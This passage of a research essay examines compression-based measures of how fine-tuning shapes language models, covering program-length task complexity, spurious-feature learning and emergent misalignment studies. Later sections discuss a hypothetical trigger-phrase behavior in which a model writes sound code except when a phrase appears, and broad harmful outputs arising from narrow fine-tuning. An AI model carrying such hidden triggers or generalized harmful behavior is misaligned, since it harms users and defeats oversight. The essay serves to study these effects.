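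Including δ in the definition resolves part of the dispute. A task can have a very short program at 70% accuracy and need a much longer one at 80%, so supporters and critics can both be right if they are considering different scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and score, without setting a maximum length or minimum score for the adaptation to count as superficial.

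Their method can confirm the hypothesis by finding a short program, but it can't refute it, because a failure to find one might only mean that the search wasn't good enough. They also have no estimate of C(T_δ), the task's complexity without a model, so they can't measure how much information pretraining contributed. They suggest that this amount could help assess the risk of releasing a model's weights, since a model that contains little information about a dangerous task would not make the task easier.

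### Writing a training set into a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build three kinds of program. A prompt program contains a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question. An adapter program contains the trained adapter weights. A data program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them each time it runs.

The data program is a prequential code stored in a file. Like the receiver described earlier, it decodes each compressed batch and trains the model on it before decoding the next. After the last batch, it uses the fine-tuned model to answer the test questions. Unlike the receiver, it also has to obtain the inputs.

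Under the definition, a program can use only its own contents, the model's weights, and the test question. It must therefore contain any questions it trains on, so its length should include the questions as well as the answers. The paper's appendix says that the team estimated the size of the compressed data from the model's loss on "the data", but doesn't state whether this covered the questions.

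The published size of the math task's training set may not include the questions. The paper gives the size as about 30 million bits for 395,000 examples, or 76 bits per example. At 3 bits per token, a 50-token question alone would take 150 bits. Many of the examples are variations on a smaller set of problems, so a model that has trained on similar ones might compress a question and its solution to 76 bits. But 76 bits is also about what one would expect for the solution alone. If the figure leaves out the questions, the published lengths of the data programs are too short to be valid upper bounds.

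The total also includes the Python script, which makes up a large part of the shortest programs. The script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. The 4,358-bit math program from the opening section probably used a prompt, as its length suggests, and if so, the compressed prompt took only 654 bits. Running the model with no adaptation needs a 2,952-bit script.

### The trade-off between length and score

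The team tested three pretrained models on the GSM8K math problems, on English-to-French translation, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple rules such as writing only in lowercase. For each way of building programs, they tried a range of settings and kept every program that no other program beat on both length and score. For the data programs, they doubled the number of examples from 8 up to 32,768 and also used the full training set.

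The best short programs were prompts, which gave modest gains for the fewest bits. Among programs of medium length, training on compressed examples did better. The longest programs on the curve contained adapter weights, except in one case where the program apparently contained the whole fine-tuned model.

| Pretrained model and task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
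| Olmo3-32B, math | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, math | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, math | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B, math | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 without adaptation. The two rows for Olmo3-32B show that gaining the last 6.2 points required a program about 275 times as long. Even the largest programs did not score much higher.

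Adapters were among the longest programs partly because of which adapters the team tested. The team stored ordinary LoRA weights at 16 bits each, so a rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take about 131,000 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA reduces the number of bits by learning how many parameters to keep and how precisely to store them. But the 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters that *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found so effective would take at most 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. A random seed can specify which parameters they are, so programs of that kind might compete with prompts.

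The 50-billion-bit program for SmolLM3 is far from the shortest possible. Storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 50 billion bits, so the program almost certainly contains the entire fine-tuned model. That model was trained on the full math dataset, which takes about 30 million bits to store by the paper's estimate. A program could instead store the dataset, decode it, and repeat the training from the pretrained weights. This program would reach the same score and be more than 500 times shorter, even if the questions added 150 bits each. The paper's statement that pretrained models can require gigabytes of program to reach their best performance therefore describes the programs the team found, not the complexity of the task.

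Earlier work had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. An example from Vergara-Browne and colleagues shows that this figure overstates how much information fine-tuning adds, although they write that it understates it. For SmolLM3, 1 bit per parameter comes to 3 billion bits, about 100 times the estimated size of the math dataset that determined those changes.

They also tried combining two kinds of program. The combined program stored a few batches of data and a small set of numbers controlling how strongly each batch's update affected each layer. It did not improve on the existing curves. They note that this could mean either that the curves are close to the best possible or that this combination was a poor one.

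### Before and after post-training

Post-training, the additional training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, greatly shortened the programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference on either task. Scores also rose. SmolLM3's best math score went from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its best IFEval score went from 49.6% to 70.5%.

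Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, the post-training data for both models included training data for these two tasks, which seriously complicates this conclusion. SmolLM3's data, for example, contained synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and instructions built on IFEval's rules. A model that has already trained on a task needs less information to do it, and the team acknowledges that this could explain part of the drop. To check, they ran the same comparison on translation and on a task about the relationship between sentences.

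As in the pre-teaching experiment, earlier training put information into the weights that later measurements did not count. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes by the paper's estimate. A drop from 5 million bits to 10,000 describes how much easier the task has become for the next person to use the model, and leaves out the information used to make it easier.

Olmo3-7B with random weights scored 26.6% on IFEval but only 1.1% in math. Some of IFEval's rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy with meaningless text, so roughly the first 25 percentage points of an IFEval score may reflect little of what pretraining contributed.

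### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared directly

EDL and program length are both reported in bits and use prequential coding, but they measure different things. EDL counts only the labels and subtracts an estimate of their noise. Program length counts the script and, by definition, the inputs, and subtracts nothing. If a worked solution could be phrased in many ways, the length of a data program includes all the bits that specify the wording, while EDL subtracts the part of them that the final model can't predict.

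A data program can be thousands of times longer than the EDL for the same training run. In the opening section's multiple-choice example, 1,000 answers take 276 bits, of which 76 are EDL. A data program for that run would also need to contain the 1,000 questions, which take 300,000 bits at 100 tokens each and 3 bits per token. With a 2,832-bit script, the program comes to about 303,000 bits, roughly 4,000 times the EDL.

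EDL describes one training procedure at a chosen number of examples, whatever score the model reaches, whereas task complexity fixes the score and allows any method, including prompting without training. A behavior can therefore have low task complexity because of a good prompt, even though the model learns it slowly through fine-tuning. This makes EDL more relevant to what a given training procedure will do, and task complexity more relevant to what a determined user could get from the model.

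A single set of experiments could provide both. Researchers would need to record the losses on the inputs and the labels separately, along with the final test loss, the task score and the length of the script at each dataset size. They could then check whether tasks with a low EDL also have short programs.

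## Whether codelength predicts which behavior training selects

Two rules that agree on every training example have the same codelength on that dataset. In the opening section's example, every question was short, so this applies to "always answer in French" and "answer in French when the question is short". Their codelength doesn't predict which rule the model will follow when a user asks a long question. Even for a Bayesian learner, it reflects the combined prior weight of all the rules that fit the data, so it doesn't show which rule has more weight.

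### A separate dataset for each rule

A researcher can compare the two rules by building, for each rule, a dataset that the other rule doesn't fit. Both contain the same mixture of short and long questions, but every answer in the first is in French, while in the second only the long questions have English answers. If French text is harder for the model to predict than English, the researcher also has to subtract that noise, using one of the baselines described earlier.

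Suppose the number of bits needed to learn each rule levels off at 20 for "always" and 26 for "only when short". For a Bayesian learner, "always" then has 2⁶ = 64 times the prior weight of "only when short". Training on short questions alone can't change this ratio, since both rules predict every label equally well. When the first long question arrives, the learner still assigns odds of 64 to 1 to a French answer.

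Gradient training doesn't have to follow these odds. Training on separate datasets measures how hard each rule is to learn when the other doesn't fit, but both rules fit the original training data. Researchers have tested whether these measurements predict which rule training selects, mostly on simple features of text and images.

### Intended and spurious features in language models

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test, motivated by a puzzle about BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Such a model accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of examples with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment". But classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors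 with over 90% accuracy, so the model relied on a weak feature when a better one was available.

To study this choice, they built tasks with two features. The target feature always determines the label, and the spurious feature usually accompanies it. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the sentence begins with a word such as "often". At first, half of the 2,000 training sentences had both features and half had neither, so either feature predicted every label. They then added counterexamples, which had the spurious feature but not the target, at rates from 0.1% to 50%.

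Each feature had its own dataset for measuring prequential codelength. For the spurious feature, the model learned to tell sentences with only that feature from sentences with neither. For the target feature, it learned to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, so the spurious feature was no help. Training could change all the model's parameters, so these codelengths are for fine-tuning rather than for a probe on frozen vectors. The ratio of the spurious feature's codelength to the target's is above 1 when the target is easier to learn.

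One experiment measured, for 20 pairs of features, the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model's F-score exceeded 0.99. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio of the competing feature's codelength to the target's was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, and between −0.50 and −0.74 for three other models. When the target had the shorter codelength, models used it even with no counterexamples, so codelength correctly predicted which of two rules they would learn when both fit the training data equally well.

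The weaker correlations are imprecise because there are only 20 pairs. A measured −0.50 could plausibly come from a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. The results also depend on how one scores the models. In an online summary of the study, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average F-score instead, and the correlation is 0.73 for GPT-2. It is 0.14 for a network built on fixed word vectors, because that network needed 50% counterexamples on most tasks whatever the ratio.

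A companion experiment used a small network with random weights and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which had a slightly shorter codelength than the spurious feature, the network needed counterexamples in only 0.1% of the data. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still made errors with far more counterexamples. That target's codelength was 398 kilobits, while a uniform code would take 200. Lovering and colleagues attribute codelengths above the uniform code's to classifiers that overfit the small early blocks. The ratio therefore partly measures overconfidence, and calibrating the classifiers would change it.

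Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it target outputs, shows a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the target feature was present and negatively when it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. Average reward on prompts with only one of the features rose with the codelength ratio. In three tasks with progressively harder targets, the model stopped relying on the spurious feature at 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples.

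As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that a short codelength causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training the model on a related task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses it more. The codelength also has to be measured before fine-tuning, because training can change it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, a 2021 paper that also measures extractability by codelength, reports that training meant to stop a model from relying on a feature can make that feature easier to extract.

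### When a more complex rule replaces a shortcut

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* explains why evidence against a shortcut changes the choice. It treats a trained network as if it had picked the shortest two-part code for its training labels. A rule that takes C bits to learn and leaves a loss of d bits on each label has a total cost, over n examples, of

C + n × d bits.

Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to learn and leaves 0.2 bits per example, while a more accurate rule takes 250 bits and leaves 0.05. The totals are equal at

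n = (250 − 50) / (0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 1,333 examples.

| Examples | Shortcut (bits) | More accurate rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 255 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 300 |
| 1,333 | 317 | 317 |
| 10,000 | 2,050 | 750 |

Pretraining can change the dataset size at which the two totals cross. If a pretrained model already has most of what the accurate rule requires, so that learning it takes 80 bits, the accurate rule has the shorter total codelength after 200 examples. If learning it takes 40 bits, the accurate rule has the shorter total from the start. When both rules fit the data equally well, d is the same for both and the totals never cross, so the theory predicts that the network will use whichever rule takes fewer bits to learn, at every dataset size.

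The same arithmetic shows how much counterexamples favor the target feature in the 2021 experiments. A model that relies on the spurious feature can at best learn how often that feature occurs with each label. The model's remaining loss per example, multiplied by the 2,000 examples, is the most extra bits the target feature can take to learn and still give the shorter total codelength.

| Rate of counterexamples | Loss left by the spurious feature (bits per example) | Extra learning cost the target can have (bits) |
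|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 142 |
| 10% | 0.376 | 752 |
| 50% | 0.689 | 1,377 |

By this calculation, the difference between the two codelengths should predict which behavior training selects, and their ratio should be only a rough substitute. Lovering and colleagues found the expected relationship with both, so their results don't show which is the better predictor.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests the theory with a network that has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The color of each image is also related to the label, but the relationship is reversed in one group of images. In one experiment that group makes up a quarter of the data, so color alone predicts 75% of the labels and the digit's shape predicts all of them. In another, the two groups are equal in size and 15% of the labels contradict the digit. A column of pixels,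 called a watermark, identifies the group. A network that memorizes all 100 watermark patterns can combine them with color to predict every label, while shape gives at most 85% accuracy.

The researchers measured each feature's complexity on a dataset in which they had shuffled all the other features. They trained new networks from random weights on increasing amounts of this data and took the area between the learning curve and the final loss as the feature's complexity. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature in the test images began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. Networks stopped relying mainly on color at smaller dataset sizes when the colors were noisier, and they needed more data to switch to watermarks when the set of watermarks was larger.

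More data did not always lead to a more reliable rule. In the watermark experiment, the networks relied most on the digit's shape at an intermediate dataset size. With more data, they relied on it less as they learned the watermarks, which would not help them classify images with unfamiliar watermarks.

These are strong results for a simple setting. The networks had only two hidden layers and no pretraining, and the features were easy to separate. The networks also moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

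The correlation also doesn't show whether the networks used the feature with the shorter codelength so far or the one with the lower current loss. The method allows for partly learned versions of each feature. If the loss is the same on the shuffled and original data, the version with the shortest total codelength is the one trained on all n examples, and that total equals the ordinary prequential codelength of n labels. The theory then predicts that a network will use the feature with the shorter codelength so far. This can differ for a while from the feature with the lower current loss, as it did in the parity example. But changes in noise or complexity would usually move the point where the codelengths cross and the point where the losses cross in the same direction, so a high correlation is consistent with either explanation. Only the exact position of the switch could distinguish them,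 and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

### Why rare behavior nearly disappears from the average

A rule that applies to few inputs has little effect on the average loss. Donoway and colleagues model this with a distribution of separate kinds of input. If a rule saves Δ bits per label on a share π of the inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by about π × Δ. A rule that saves 1 bit on 0.1% of inputs therefore lowers it by about 0.001 bits per example.

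Such a rule saves 10 bits over 10,000 examples. By the crossover calculation, training would not favor the rule if learning it took more than 10 bits, and a rule that took 250 bits to learn would need 250,000 examples to save that many. The saving is also very hard to measure. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1 bit, a researcher needs a million test examples to get a standard error of 0.001 bits. In addition, 37% of random training sets with 1,000 examples would contain no input of the rare kind, so their codelength would be the same with or without the rule.

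This is a serious problem for behaviors that are rare but dangerous, such as a model that writes sound code except when a particular phrase appears in the request. The exception barely affects a codelength averaged over ordinary requests. Researchers can measure it on a dataset of only requests with that phrase, where the rule saves a full bit per label. That measurement shows how easily the model learns the behavior from concentrated examples, but not whether ordinary training will produce it.

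Rare behavior can also arise without any training examples of it, if it follows from a rule the model learned on common inputs. The average loss doesn't show this either.

### Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers in unrelated areas. The rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything" fit a medical dataset equally well, so the dataset's codelength can't explain why the model often learns something closer to the broad rule.

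A codelength test would use two datasets with the same questions on many subjects. All the answers would be harmful in one dataset, and only the medical answers would be harmful in the other. If the broad behavior took fewer bits to learn, that would help explain why narrow training produces it. Several studies from 2026 address the same question with other measures. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison that measured efficiency and stability rather than codelength, and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one.

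Zhang and colleagues themselves compared the loss on the training data with how harmless a model's answers were elsewhere. In most cases, models with a lower training loss gave more harmful answers on other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular relationship by measuring the share of unsafe answers inside and outside the training domain. They fine-tuned five models with many different settings and applied a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For each pair of domains, the results then fell close to one line:

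probit(rate outside) ≈ a + b × probit(rate inside).

For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the line explained 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe behavior. To use the line, a researcher also needs the rate inside the domain, which is known only after fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representations before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers will be afterward. The predictor is the distance between a test prompt's representation and the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses averages over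 groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker. The result suggests that misalignment decreases gradually with distance from the training prompts, so a codelength test that compares only a narrow rule with a universal one would miss the intermediate cases.

Distance also helps predict whether a behavior spreads from one system prompt to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single system prompt, on behaviors ranging from sycophancy to mentioning goblins. Before training, they compared the model's internal representations under that prompt with those under its default system prompt. The farther apart these were, the more the behavior was confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

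Superficial features of the data can also change the outcome. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. A model can probably learn to write shorter answers in very few bits, so length could act as a shortcut. A codelength comparison of narrow and broad misalignment would therefore need harmful and harmless answers of similar length and format.

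### The case for the optimization path

Some of the evidence suggests that the course of training matters more than which rule has the shortest description. Gradient training is driven by the current loss, and little loss remains once a shortcut predicts the labels well. When a model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5, the gradient on its output score is 0.5 in size. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01, or 50 times smaller. Training can therefore stop or become very slow before the model learns a better rule.

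In the hardest task Cruz and colleagues tested, GPT-2 apparently learned to write negative text for every prompt when the data contained many counterexamples, although following the target feature would have earned more reward. They suggest that reinforcement learning is less likely than ordinary fine-tuning to reach the best policy.

Earlier training can also change how far a later behavior spreads. Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness as the rate of a behavior under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. When they trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then again under a specific one, narrowness after the second stage was 4.8 points instead of 63.5. This is unsurprising, since the model already mentioned goblins everywhere. In a more informative experiment, they used ordinary web text to train the model to respond to a "playful" prompt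 as it would by default. Narrowness for sycophancy learned later fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. A comparison run that barely changed the distance between the prompts still lowered narrowness to 16.9, so part of the drop may have come from the extra training.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behavior usually spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. For spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself questions, the slope b was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Sycophancy spread about equally in both cases.

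But changing the starting weights or the trainable layers doesn't provide a clear case against codelength, because either change alters the learner, and prequential codelength always describes a particular learner. If a researcher measured the narrow and broad behaviors again from the new starting weights, or with only the last layers trainable, the codelengths might change in line with the behavior that training selects.

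A clearer case would keep the starting weights, data and trainable parameters the same and vary only the training path. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. According to the abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they tried 29 learning schedules, and no run combined a similar or lower training loss with better behavior on other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Both results are evidence against the path having a large effect, at least in these settings. However, the schedules may all have led to much the same solution, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on only one model and dataset.

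A direct test would fine-tune many copies of a model on data that fits two rules, changing only the order of the examples, and then check which rule each copy follows on inputs where the rules disagree. If the rules' codelengths differ by 6 bits, the Bayesian odds are 64 to 1, so about 64 copies in 65 should follow the rule with the shorter codelength. A nearly even split, or one that depended on which examples came first, would be evidence that the optimization path determines which rule a copy learns.
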